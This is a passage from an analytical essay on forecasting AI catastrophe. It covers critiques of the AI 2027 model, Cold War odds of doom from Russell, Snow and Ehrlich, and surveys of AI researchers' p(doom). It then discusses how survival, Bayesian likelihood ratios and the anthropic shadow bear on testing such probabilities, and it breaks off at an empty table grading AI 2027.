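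Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points, which led to changes in the model, but had been too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. He thinks a flawed model still helps because it lets people like titotal see the forecaster's reasoning. The versions he revised in 2025 gave medians of 2029 and 2030, compared with 2027 and 2028 in the originals. In December 2025 he and Jurkovic reported a programming error that had made the second version's median about nine months too early. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

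The criticism weakens the model more than the 2027 date. A reader in April 2025 could easily have believed that an impartial calculation pointed to 2027, when the calculation mostly reflected what the forecasters already found plausible. Recht objects that charts and simulations make such forecasts look more objective than they are, and that objection is fair here. But Lifland had never fully trusted the model either. His own median in April 2025 was 2030, two or three years later than the model's, because he allowed for things it left out. FutureSearch's forecasters gave still later dates, which *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* partly attributes to the difficulty of considering every factor when working within a model. Even so, the first edition should have included the disclaimer about judgment.

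### What the two disclaimers leave standing

Ehrlich and the AI Futures Project both expected real events to differ in detail from their stories, but they were not equally sure of the main claim. Ehrlich said that his stories were not predictions, yet he plainly expected the famine that ran through all of them, and elsewhere in the book he stated it as a certainty. The AI Futures Project said that it was trying to predict, but it stated elsewhere that it was quite unsure, so it was less confident than the title *AI 2027* suggests.

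Ehrlich gave his scenarios no odds. When 1979 ended, Mexico's government was still in place and there were still fish in the sea, but he and his critics could disagree about whether he had predicted otherwise. Jurkovic published a forecast that gave the superhuman coder a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and a 90 percent chance by 2040. If it has not arrived by 2040, he can't claim that he only described a scenario.

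Lifland's distribution is harder to prove wrong. His 80 percent interval began in 2026 and ran past 2050, so it included almost any date in the next 25 years. That was probably an honest report of how little anyone knew. But someone with such a wide interval has no basis for distinguishing March 2027 from March 2029, and the story includes specific months only for the sake of the narrative.

The distributions behind *AI 2027*, though careful, also stop at the date of a superhuman coder, the first big step in the plot. The medians that the group reported are for AGI. Neither gives the probability that the committee votes for the race, that an AI wants what Agent-4 wants, or that it kills anyone or causes human extinction.

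## Odds of catastrophe stated in the Cold War and now

*AI 2027* gives no odds of catastrophe, but other people have. They began doing so long before many people worried about AI, and some of the old numbers are more definite than most of the new ones.

### Russell's three to one

Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and mathematical logician who campaigned against nuclear weapons, said in Playboy's interview *Bertrand Russell* (1963) that humanity might easily die out before the century was over. "Speaking as a mathematician", he put the odds at "about three to one against survival", or a 75 percent chance of extinction by the end of 2000. Like Hubinger's warning about AI, his estimate has an event, a deadline and a probability.

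Russell didn't use any mathematics to reach his estimate. He stressed the risk of an accidental war, perhaps started by someone mistaking a meteor on a radar screen for a missile, and he thought this risk was growing. Asked how destructive such a war would be, he called himself an "uninformed person" and said only that it would kill at least half the people of America and Russia and everyone in Western Europe and Britain. That comes to roughly half a billion deaths in a world of 3.2 billion people. He never explained how he got from that minimum to extinction.

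In February 1958, he had given humanity an even chance of existing in 40 years, according to a news item reprinted in International Socialist Review (1958). If the risk is the same every year, those odds imply a risk of about 1.7 percent a year, and his 1963 odds imply more than 3.5 percent. He had doubled his estimate of the yearly risk after five years without a nuclear war, though the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was a good reason to raise it.

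Playboy also reminded Russell of an October 1961 rally where he had told the crowd that they would be lucky if any of them were alive in a year. He answered that "we have been extremely lucky so far". After Cuba this was not an absurd answer, but he didn't mention anything that would have made him lower his number. He seems to have been content with how the magazine presented him. The Russell Archives catalogue entry *BRACERS Record Detail for 127997* (2015) records that he wrote to Playboy that March to say the interview was fine. In the same interview he called the population problem "rather exaggerated".

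### Snow's certainty

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a talk to a meeting of American scientists in December 1960, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow described two possible futures. If governments agreed to limit nuclear weapons, beginning with a halt to tests, they would run a "finite risk". If they didn't, the arms race would speed up, and China and several other countries would have nuclear bombs within six years. "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," he said, and he called this a certainty. People often remember him as having called nuclear war within ten years a statistical certainty, but he predicted only that some bombs would go off, and only if governments failed to agree on limits.

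Snow's warning was a conditional forecast that some bombs would explode by 1970 "through accident, or folly, or madness". That could have meant a war or just a single blast at an air base.

Snow based his figure of ten years on what he called the statistical truth that if enough countries make enough bombs, some will go off. This is sound over a long enough period, because even a small yearly chance eventually adds up to near certainty. But getting a figure of ten years requires a yearly chance, and Snow didn't give one. A yearly chance of 5 percent adds up to about 40 percent over a decade, and reaching 99 percent would take a yearly chance of about 37 percent.

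China tested a bomb in 1964, within Snow's six years, but by the end of 1970 no nuclear weapon had exploded except in tests. It is debatable whether his condition held, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the air, in space and under water, but they went on testing underground and the arms race continued. Time's *A State of Siege* (1968) reports a lecture in which Snow warned of famine "perhaps in ten years", the same period he had given in his nuclear warning, which he had stated as a certainty.

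### Ehrlich's even money

Ehrlich gave his best-known odds on a visit to London: "If I were a gambler, I would take even money that England will not ..." Sources disagree on the date. The BBC's *Paul Ehrlich*, a page from its statistics program, gives 1968, and *Too many people?* (Lyons, 2003) gives 1969. Ridley's *England should no longer exist by now, according to Paul Ehrlich* places the remark in a speech to the "British Institute For Biology" in September 1971.

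1969 seems the most likely year for Ehrlich's remark. *Paul Ehrlich and the madness of climate alarmists* (Woudhuysen, 2023) quotes the editor of New Scientist, who recalled it as the last thing Ehrlich said before boarding his plane home that year. *The Optimum population for Britain* (Taylor, 1970) records that the Institute of Biology held a symposium in London in September 1969 on the best size for Britain's population, but the library's entry for the book doesn't show that Ehrlich attended. Perhaps the editor told the story in print two years later, and someone mistook the magazine's date for the date of the speech.

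Someone who accepts an even bet thinks the chance of winning is at least 50 percent, so Ehrlich's number is a minimum. It is less clear what event he was betting on, but he can't have meant that everyone in England would be dead, because he also said that by 2000 the United Kingdom would be a small group of impoverished islands with some 70 million hungry inhabitants. The BBC reports that he qualified that forecast with "if current trends continued". He offered no other basis for the odds.

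Asked decades later about his bet that England would disappear, Ehrlich conceded that he would have lost, but added that the English were "having all kinds of problems, just like everybody else". Econlib (2015) points out that he was also defending the England remark when he said that timing means something different to an ecologist. He hardly needed either excuse, since he could have replied that events given a 50 percent chance should fail to happen about half the time. Critics have not always reported the odds accurately either. The Washington Examiner writes that he called England's disappearance "likely".

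### Asking AI researchers

In 1963 Playboy asked one philosopher for the odds of extinction. Survey organizers now ask thousands of AI researchers similar questions, so readers can see how much the answers differ. AI Impacts, a small research group, has run the best-known of these surveys. Its 2023 survey received replies from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences.

For one question, the survey's respondents had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The full wording is in *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* on Manifold, a prediction-market site, because users there can bet on the median answer in the next survey. In 2023 the median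 for the worst outcome was 5 percent. That figure depends on the assumption about machines, and the question sets no deadline.

The median was also 5 percent in 2016 and 2022. It is odd that the figure stayed the same while AI improved enormously. Perhaps the researchers had expected the progress, or perhaps many people write 5 percent when asked about something dreadful that they think is unlikely. The median was at least 10 percent in the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, but that question also counted a severe loss of human power.

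In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting ordinary world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent.

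The highest recent estimates come from people who work on preventing such a catastrophe. In February 2026, the organizers of a meeting of leading figures in AI safety asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine let the organizers publish their answers. The median was 25 percent, the middle half ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and most of the people asked had chosen their careers because they thought the risk was high.

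The institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who make precise forecasts about AI every month. In a later round, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the organizers asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity. For many questions in that round, participants also gave separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. Unlike a single p(doom), these conditional forecasts show how much of a person's worry depends on fast progress.

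### Individual estimates and a statement without odds

The individual estimates that journalists repeat most often are less careful. Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. He has also said that his own estimate would be above 50 percent if he didn't allow for the views of colleagues who worry less. People who quote him rarely say whether the figure they use takes those views into account.

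In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. He set no deadline and did not define "badly". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has put the risk below 0.01 percent, also without a deadline.

The warning with the most famous signatories gives no probability or date. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other large risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. A signer could put the risk at 1 percent or 90 percent and expect the danger in five years or in fifty. This vagueness made it easy for them all to sign. The statement recommends a priority and assumes a risk without giving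 its size, so no event could show it to be false.

| Who | Event | Deadline | Number | Method | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, 1960 | some nuclear bombs go off | 1970 | certain, if there is no agreement on tests | general argument from statistics | warned of famine instead by 1968 |
| Russell, 1963 | human extinction | end of 2000 | 75% | judgment, mostly about accidental war | up from 50% in 1958 |
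| Ehrlich, about 1969 | England no longer exists | 2000 | at least 50% | judgment, from current trends | conceded he would have lost |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | median 3%, middle half 0.25% to 12% | months of forecasting and debate | few changed their minds |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | the same | 2100 | median 0.38%, upper quartile 1% | the same | the same |
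| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | extremely bad long-run outcome | none | median 5% | questionnaire | same median as in 2016 and 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | extinction | none | none | signatures | none |
| Hinton, 2024 | AI causes human extinction | about 2054 | 10% to 20% | own judgment, adjusted toward colleagues' | up from about 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | before 2100 | median 25%, middle half 14% to 50% | questionnaire | not yet repeated |

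The Cold War odds were higher than most of today's and had closer deadlines. Each came from one person who had not systematically consulted others. All the odds in the table are judgments rather than results from a tested model, although months of debate made the tournament's better informed.

### How the answer depends on the question

AI Impacts asked everyone who took its 2023 survey two questions about catastrophe: the question with five outcomes, and one of three direct questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One of the three had no deadline, another specified the next hundred years, and the third covered only catastrophes that happen because people cannot control advanced AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5 percent for three of the four questions and 10 percent for the other.

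The exception was the question about losing control. This is strange, because a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Different people answered the different versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a cause probably made the event easier to believe, as Tversky and Kahneman found with the invasion of Poland. The hundred-year deadline made no difference to the median. Either researchers think nearly all the risk falls within those hundred years, or they didn't pay the deadline much attention.

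The format of an answer can affect estimates far more than this. When the tournament's organizers surveyed members of the public, people who answered in percentages gave a few percent for human extinction by 2100. Others saw examples of very rare events and answered as "one in so many", and their median was below one in a million. People who consider an event very unlikely may write 2 percent because it is close to the bottom of the scale they have in mind.

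Experts' estimates also depend on which event they are asked about. In the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity was 12 percent, four times their median for extinction. One of the safety leaders in the 2026 survey put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, adding that this might not make the future bad. A newspaper that reported such an answer as "odds of doom" would misstate the respondent's view.

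Some surveys that seem to contradict these numbers measure researchers' priorities rather than the probabilities they assign. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk. The team presents this as evidence against the headlines, and it does show that few researchers consider extinction their main worry. But someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

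Respondents also choose whether to answer. About 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined. He says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that too many of the questions took the point of view of people who fear extinction. If researchers like him decline, the survey will overstate the field's concern. People who find the subject painful or professionally awkward may also decline, and nobody knows which group is larger.

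The Forecasting Research Institute, a careful organization, misreported one of its own questions. Its first report on the expert panel gave a 23 percent probability to rapid AI progress by 2030, but the institute had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the "rapid" scenario. An expert could be sure that progress will be fairly fast and still expect only 23 percent of the panel to choose that label. The institute changed the text after critics objected, according to one critic's comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

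### Whether the numbers have a basis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore all of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but object that nobody has given a skeptic a reason to believe these particular probabilities. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, readers would ask for the evidence before taking the number seriously.

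Most estimates of risk rest on a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the new one. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of other drivers in the same city. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can be used to judge whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal similarly argues that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably lead to a very low estimate, but one that describes today's AI rather than the AI people fear.

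A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has destroyed a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such theory for AI. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a much shakier assumption than those behind the asteroid estimates, and it does not address whether people could control AGI.

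Narayanan and Kapoor write that without cases or a theory, the estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers". The spread of answers in the tournament supports their view. A quarter of its AI experts gave at least 12 percent, and a quarter of its superforecasters gave a number at least a hundred times smaller, though both groups had read the same arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the forecasters' explanations for their numbers and found the same speculation that anyone might produce in conversation.

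Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on questions such as elections is little reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk if she can't explain it. They add that ordinary records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who also knows it but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two disagree on only one question in a hundred, and even there their scores barely differ, so random luck on the other questions hides the gap. If ε is the 1 percent floor, the number of questions needed to tell the two apart grows as 1/ε⁴ under one common scoring rule (about a hundred million questions) and as 1/ε⁶ under another (about a trillion).

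A general habit of exaggerating rare dangers is easier to detect than this suggests. A checker could ignore the overall scores and look only at events to which the second forecaster gave 1 percent. If each event had a one-in-a-million chance, 500 of them would almost certainly pass without any happening. If each had a 1 percent chance, the probability that none would happen is under 1 percent. But a forecaster without this habit could still be badly wrong about AI, and her record wouldn't reveal it. The tournament participants' results on questions with earlier deadlines are relevant evidence, but they can't rule out an error specific to AI.

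Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most of the errors overstate the risk. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. These are good reasons to discount the median of 25 percent among safety leaders. The same reasons apply less to the superforecasters, although Narayanan and Kapoor think that people worried about extinction are also more drawn to forecasting. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they place the burden of proof on those who want governments to restrict AI. That is a defensible rule for politics, but it doesn't help estimate the risk.

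Forecasters who defend judgmental estimates answer that nobody can avoid making them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restrictions on AI are "likely to increase" existential risk, a probability judgment with no better reference class than the ones they reject. They also imply a number. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They remark that this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimism, which works out at about 0.015 percent. Such a figure is easier to dispute than a word like "negligible", which readers may take to mean one in a hundred or one in a billion.

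Defenders also point to cases in which judgment worked without a clear precedent. In December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put a 34 percent chance on Russia invading Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45 percent by late January and to 70 percent on February 11, when many commentators still argued that Russia wouldn't invade. Russia invaded on February 24. This shows that a group can adjust its forecasts to the evidence even when an event resembles few others. But the users could watch troop movements and had long experience with questions about wars. People forecasting extinction have much weaker evidence, and they disagree about whether most of it suggests a higher or lower risk.

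Narayanan accepts some kinds of AI forecasting. Like Tetlock, he co-wrote the expert panel's report, and he and Kapoor think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful to governments, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The disagreement is about extinction, and about what a government should do with a probability it can't check.

Aryeh Englander, a doctoral researcher on AI risk whose views Marcus published, argues that a p(doom) matters only in relation to a threshold at which someone would act differently. If a government would tighten its rules at any risk above 1 percent, it doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 5 percent or 50. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports on a survey about AI and national security that used the same idea. Respondents compared the probability of a catastrophe with the highest level at which they would still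 push for American leadership in AI. Sixty-one percent thought the probability had reached or passed that level, though the result doesn't show what level they had in mind.

Policymakers can also accept that experts don't have a single number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, grants that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but recommends methods that describe uncertainty without assigning one probability. The simplest would be to give a range, such as "between 0.1 and 12 percent". A range represents the uncertainty more honestly than a median, and it is enough to settle a decision if all of it lies on one side of the threshold. This range, however, includes values on both sides of a 1 percent threshold. More than half of the tournament's AI experts put the risk above 1 percent, and most of its superforecasters put it below. Few people on either side changed their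 minds after months of argument, with prizes for persuading others.

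## What evidence can count against a stated probability

Forecasters who cannot settle a disagreement by argument may hope that events will settle it. If a predicted event does not happen, that can be strong evidence against a stated probability close to 100 percent, but it is very weak evidence against a low one.

### Popper's difficulty

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) argued that a scientific theory has to rule something out, so that some observation could refute it. Probabilities were a problem for him because physicists use them constantly, yet a probability between 0 and 1 does not strictly rule out any observation. A fair coin has about a one in a million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row, but it will do so eventually if tossed enough times. Even if such runs kept turning up, someone determined to defend the claim that the coin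 is fair could call them all one rare stretch of a much longer series.

Someone who attributes observations to coincidence can explain anything, even gravity. Popper gave the example of supposing that particles move entirely at random, and that everything people have ever seen fall did so by coincidence during one period of an extremely long history. Such a period would probably occur if the history were long enough. Popper called this kind of speculation metaphysical and thought it useless to science, because people can do it whatever they observe.

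Popper's remedy was for scientists to decide to treat extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis had forbidden them, and so never to attribute a reproducible effect to an accumulation of accidents. This leaves open how improbable a result has to be, but Popper pointed out that with enough trials the exact cut-off hardly matters. In a million tosses of a fair coin, there is a 1 percent chance that the share of heads will differ from one half by more than 0.13 percentage points. With a cut-off of one in a million, the margin grows only to 0.24 points. A coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time will fail this test of fairness with either cut-off.

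A forecast of catastrophe gets only one trial, so whether the outcome counts against it depends on the cut-off. Suppose a rule rejects any forecast that gave less than a 5 percent chance to what actually happened. If humanity survives, the rule rejects only claims that extinction was more than 95 percent likely. Snow's certainty that nuclear bombs would go off by 1970 fails, provided that his condition held. Russell's 75 percent chance of extinction by the end of 2000 passes, because it left a 25 percent chance of survival. A claim of a 10 percent chance of extinction passes at any cut-off that anyone would seriously propose.

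Popper would not have applied his rule to such forecasts. He limited it to reproducible effects, since a physicist who saw a freak event only once could never establish what had happened. At the time he also understood a probability as a frequency in a long series, so "one in six" describes a run of dice throws and not the next throw. On that view, a p(doom) is hardly a probability. It makes better sense as a degree of belief, an interpretation Popper considered and rejected because he could not see how physicists would test it.

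### How far survival should move a reader

Bayesian statisticians treat probabilities as degrees of belief. To work out how much a result should shift someone from one view toward another, they multiply the odds the person gave beforehand by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the result was on the first view divided by how probable it was on the second.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by a certain date, a second gives 1 percent, and a reader finds them equally credible. The date passes without a catastrophe. The first forecaster had given this outcome a 90 percent chance and the second 99 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The reader's even odds become 0.91 to 1, or about 48 to 52, so she should trust the first forecaster only slightly less than before.

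| Stated chance of catastrophe | Likelihood ratio against a rival who said 1% | Even odds become | Independent claims that must all fail to give 20 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 48 to 52 | 32 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 34 to 66 | 5 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 20 to 80 | 3 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1 to 99 | 1 |

The last column is the product of the ratios. After 32 failures of a 10 percent claim, the combined ratio is 0.91 to the 32nd power, or about 0.047, which is 21 to 1 against the claim. If each claim covered a new decade, this would take 320 years. Shorter deadlines make the test much faster. If someone gave a 20 percent chance of disaster within a year, as Shlegeris did, and renewed the warning every year, the ratio would be more than 20 to 1 against the claim after 15 years without a disaster.

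Choosing a more optimistic rival hardly changes the result for a 10 percent claim. The claim gives survival a probability of 0.90, and no rival can give it more than 1, so the ratio can't fall below 0.90. But survival favors the 10 percent claim over a 99 percent claim by a factor of 90, because the 99 percent claim gives survival a probability of only 0.01. Survival can therefore be a good reason to believe a moderate warning if the only alternative is an extreme one.

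Critics of AI warnings who point out that "we are still here" have an excellent reply to anyone who was nearly certain of doom by now, a respectable reply to Russell, and almost no reply to someone who put the chance at 10 percent. The warners' answer that nothing has refuted them is just as weak. Our survival so far doesn't support a claim that gave it a 90 percent chance, particularly when the rival claim gave it a slightly higher one.

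Another way to grade forecasts is with a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The most common one, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0, the best, to 1, the worst. If no catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 10 percent scores 0.1², or 0.01. One who said 50 percent scores 0.25, and one who said 99 percent scores 0.98.

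If the event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who gave it a 10 percent chance gets 0.01. Both scores are excellent, and although the first is a hundred times better, one outcome does little to distinguish the two forecasts. The likelihood ratio of 0.91 (0.90/0.99) reflects this better than the scores do.

Forecasters like the Brier score, in which lower is better, because they get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance of an event is 10 percent, and says so, has an expected score of 0.09. If she said 1 percent to sound calm, her expected score would rise to about 0.098. If she said 99 percent so that events could easily refute her, it would rise to 0.88. Advice to be bold therefore makes a forecaster's expected score much worse if she follows it, unless she really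 is that sure.

### Missing and distant deadlines

These calculations have to be done on a set date. Popper explained in a note to the English edition of his book why an open-ended claim is so hard to refute. Two heads in a row would refute the claim that heads is always followed immediately by tails, but no run of heads could refute the claim that tails will follow eventually, because the tails might still be a thousand tosses away.

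Alexander's undated odds of extinction have this defect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between avoiding extinction for a specified period and avoiding it forever. The distinction matters because hardly anyone expects humanity to last forever. With no deadline and no named cause, the chance of extinction is close to 100 percent, so people would learn little from hearing it.

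A stated probability is much easier to test if it comes with a rough timetable. If a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe overall and places half of that probability in the next twenty years, then twenty years without a catastrophe should lower her figure to 0.10/0.90, or about 11 percent. Readers can then check whether she has lowered it.

Even a clear deadline is of little use if it is far away and both sides gave low probabilities. The tournament's median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. If humanity reaches 2101, the likelihood ratio between the experts and the superforecasters will be 0.970/0.996, or about 0.97. After 78 years, a reader who began with even odds between the two groups will have moved only to 51 to 49 in favor of the superforecasters. Reaching 20 to 1 would take 113 independent results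 of the same kind, or nearly nine thousand years if they came one after another.

### What exactly people survived

A deadline can also pass before the supposed danger has arrived. One forecaster might give a 40 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years and a 25 percent chance that it then kills everyone, which makes a 10 percent chance of extinction. Another might agree about the 40 percent but put the chance that it then kills everyone at only 2.5 percent, which makes 1 percent overall.

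If ten years pass and nobody has built superintelligence, the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, because both gave that outcome a 60 percent chance, and their disagreement remains untested. If somebody has built it and people are still alive, the ratio is 0.75/0.975, or 0.77, and even odds become 43 to 57. The 0.91 in the earlier calculation combines these two cases, so a reader who knows which one occurred should use the figure for that case.

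The difference is much larger for a claim like Yudkowsky and Soares's. If the first forecaster had thought that superintelligence would kill everyone with 95 percent probability, survival alongside it would give a ratio of 0.05/0.975, or about 20 to 1 against her. Survival in a world without superintelligence would still not count against her view of the danger. So "people have always predicted doom and we are still here" is a poor argument against Yudkowsky and Soares in particular, because humanity has never lived alongside a superintelligence.

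### When warnings depend on one another

The table's calculation holds only if the 32 failed claims are independent. If 32 people each give a 10 percent chance of the same catastrophe by the same date, there is only one test, and the ratio stays at 0.91. Warnings about different disasters can also depend on one another. A forecaster might think there is a 10 percent chance that civilization is so fragile that 32 separate disasters will all happen, and that otherwise none will. She would then give each disaster a 10 percent chance, but would also think it 90 percent likely that none of them happens. A forecaster who gave each disaster the same 10 percent chance but thought them independent would put the chance of escaping all 32 at about 3 percent.

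Dependence between forecasts can also make an old failure more informative about a new warning. Landau-Taylor, in Palladium, grants that one should judge each prediction of doom by its own reasoning, but thinks that so many similar predictions suggest a common pattern. If two forecasters use the same method, a bad miss by one counts against the method and therefore against the other's forecast, and it counts more if the first forecaster was confident. Ehrlich was almost certain of mass starvation in the 1970s, so its absence counts heavily against the way he extended trends. It would have counted very little if he had said 10 percent. If Recht is right that AI forecasters extend trends in the same way, Ehrlich's failure counts partly against their forecasts too, even when they state low probabilities.

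### The anthropic shadow

This section has so far treated survival as ordinary evidence. Some philosophers and scientists have doubted that it is, because nobody could have observed the alternative. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people can find in their past only disasters that left observers alive, so the historical record makes the worst disasters seem rarer than they are, a bias the paper calls the anthropic shadow.

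Ćirković and his colleagues' main example is a volcanic eruption so large that people have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of such an eruption in a million years, and picture 100 planets like Earth. Fifty have no eruption, and people survive on five of the fifty that do. That leaves 55 planets with people, of which five, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. If the inhabitants take one in eleven as the chance of an eruption, their estimate is too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor is larger for deadlier eruptions. They conclude that people "should have no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

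They used the argument against a well-known reassurance about particle accelerators, that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon with even more energy for billions of years without destroying them. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tried to avoid this problem. If cosmic disasters were common, people would most likely find themselves on a planet that had formed early, before a disaster could reach it. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they could put an upper limit on the rate of such disasters without relying on the mere fact that the Earth has survived.

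Ćirković and his colleagues wrote mainly about natural hazards, but others have applied the same reasoning to human ones. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, an essay against the argument, describes a version in which the Cold War could have killed everyone in 99 percent of possible worlds, and anyone alive today would still have been born in one of the rest. If that reasoning is sound, a likelihood ratio based on survival is always 1, so our survival is not evidence against even a stated probability of 99 percent.

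The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic about the volcano but not the conclusion. He argues that people who look only at past eruptions overlook another piece of evidence, their own long survival.

A numerical example illustrates his point. Suppose people find one eruption in the past eleven periods of a million years, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one half or one in eleven. Suppose also that a planet has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. If the chance of an eruption is one half, a planet has a 55 percent chance of surviving each period and only about a 0.14 percent chance of surviving all eleven. If it is one in eleven, the figures are 92 percent and 39 percent. Survival alone therefore favors the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among planets that survive, finding exactly one eruption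 favors the higher rate by about 4 to 1, which is the effect that Ćirković and his colleagues noticed. Together, the two give odds of about 72 to 1 for the lower rate, which matches the historical record.

Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, who studies the history of the Earth from her own safe planet. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died. When she instead finds people alive there after many generations, she rightly concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. An inhabitant of the Earth has the same facts about volcanoes as Jill. Thomas sees no reason for the inhabitant to draw a different conclusion merely because he would not have existed if earlier generations had died out.

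The argument for the anthropic shadow gets much of its appeal from cases such as a fishing net with six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish with this net learns nothing about how many small ones are in the pond. But the size of the holes normally doesn't depend on the fish, whereas whether people survive a long dangerous period depends a lot on how dangerous it was.

*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies two theories of how to reason from one's own existence to the Cold War. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if chance had first picked a possible world and then picked them from everyone who ever lives in it. The *self-indication assumption* gives extra weight to worlds with more people. The theories often disagree, and here they start with different probabilities that a cold war would be extremely dangerous, 50 percent and about 44 percent. Once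 people find that they have survived one, both theories favor a 10 percent risk of extinction over a 99 percent risk by 90 to 1, the same factor as in the ordinary calculation.

This method would mislead people who survived a 99 percent risk, because they would conclude from their survival that the danger had been small. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out that Bayesian reasoning has never guaranteed a good answer for every possible set of data. A fair coin that lands heads twenty times in a row will also mislead an honest observer. So few people would survive an enormous risk that a person who is alive should not assume he is one of them.

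Most of the critics reach the same conclusion with different arguments. *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that simply counting past catastrophes is probably fine, but acknowledges that many clever people disagree.

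## Interim predictions and bets

Before a forecast's deadline, people can check its interim predictions about what they will see along the way. Such a check is informative only if someone who rejects the final forecast would have expected to see something different.

Suppose a passenger predicts that her train will reach a bridge at four o'clock and that the bridge will collapse under it. If the train leaves every station on schedule, she is probably right about the time. But passengers who think the bridge is sound expect to reach it at the same time, so the punctual stops aren't evidence of whether it will collapse. Evidence about that would have to come from inspecting the bridge or finding out how it behaved under lighter trains.

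### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* tells a story with many checkable details. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, the AI Futures Project converted each numerical prediction into a pace. If something takes six months in the story and nine months in reality, the pace is 67 percent. The group put the overall pace at about 65 percent and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. It graded the story again in August.

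| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
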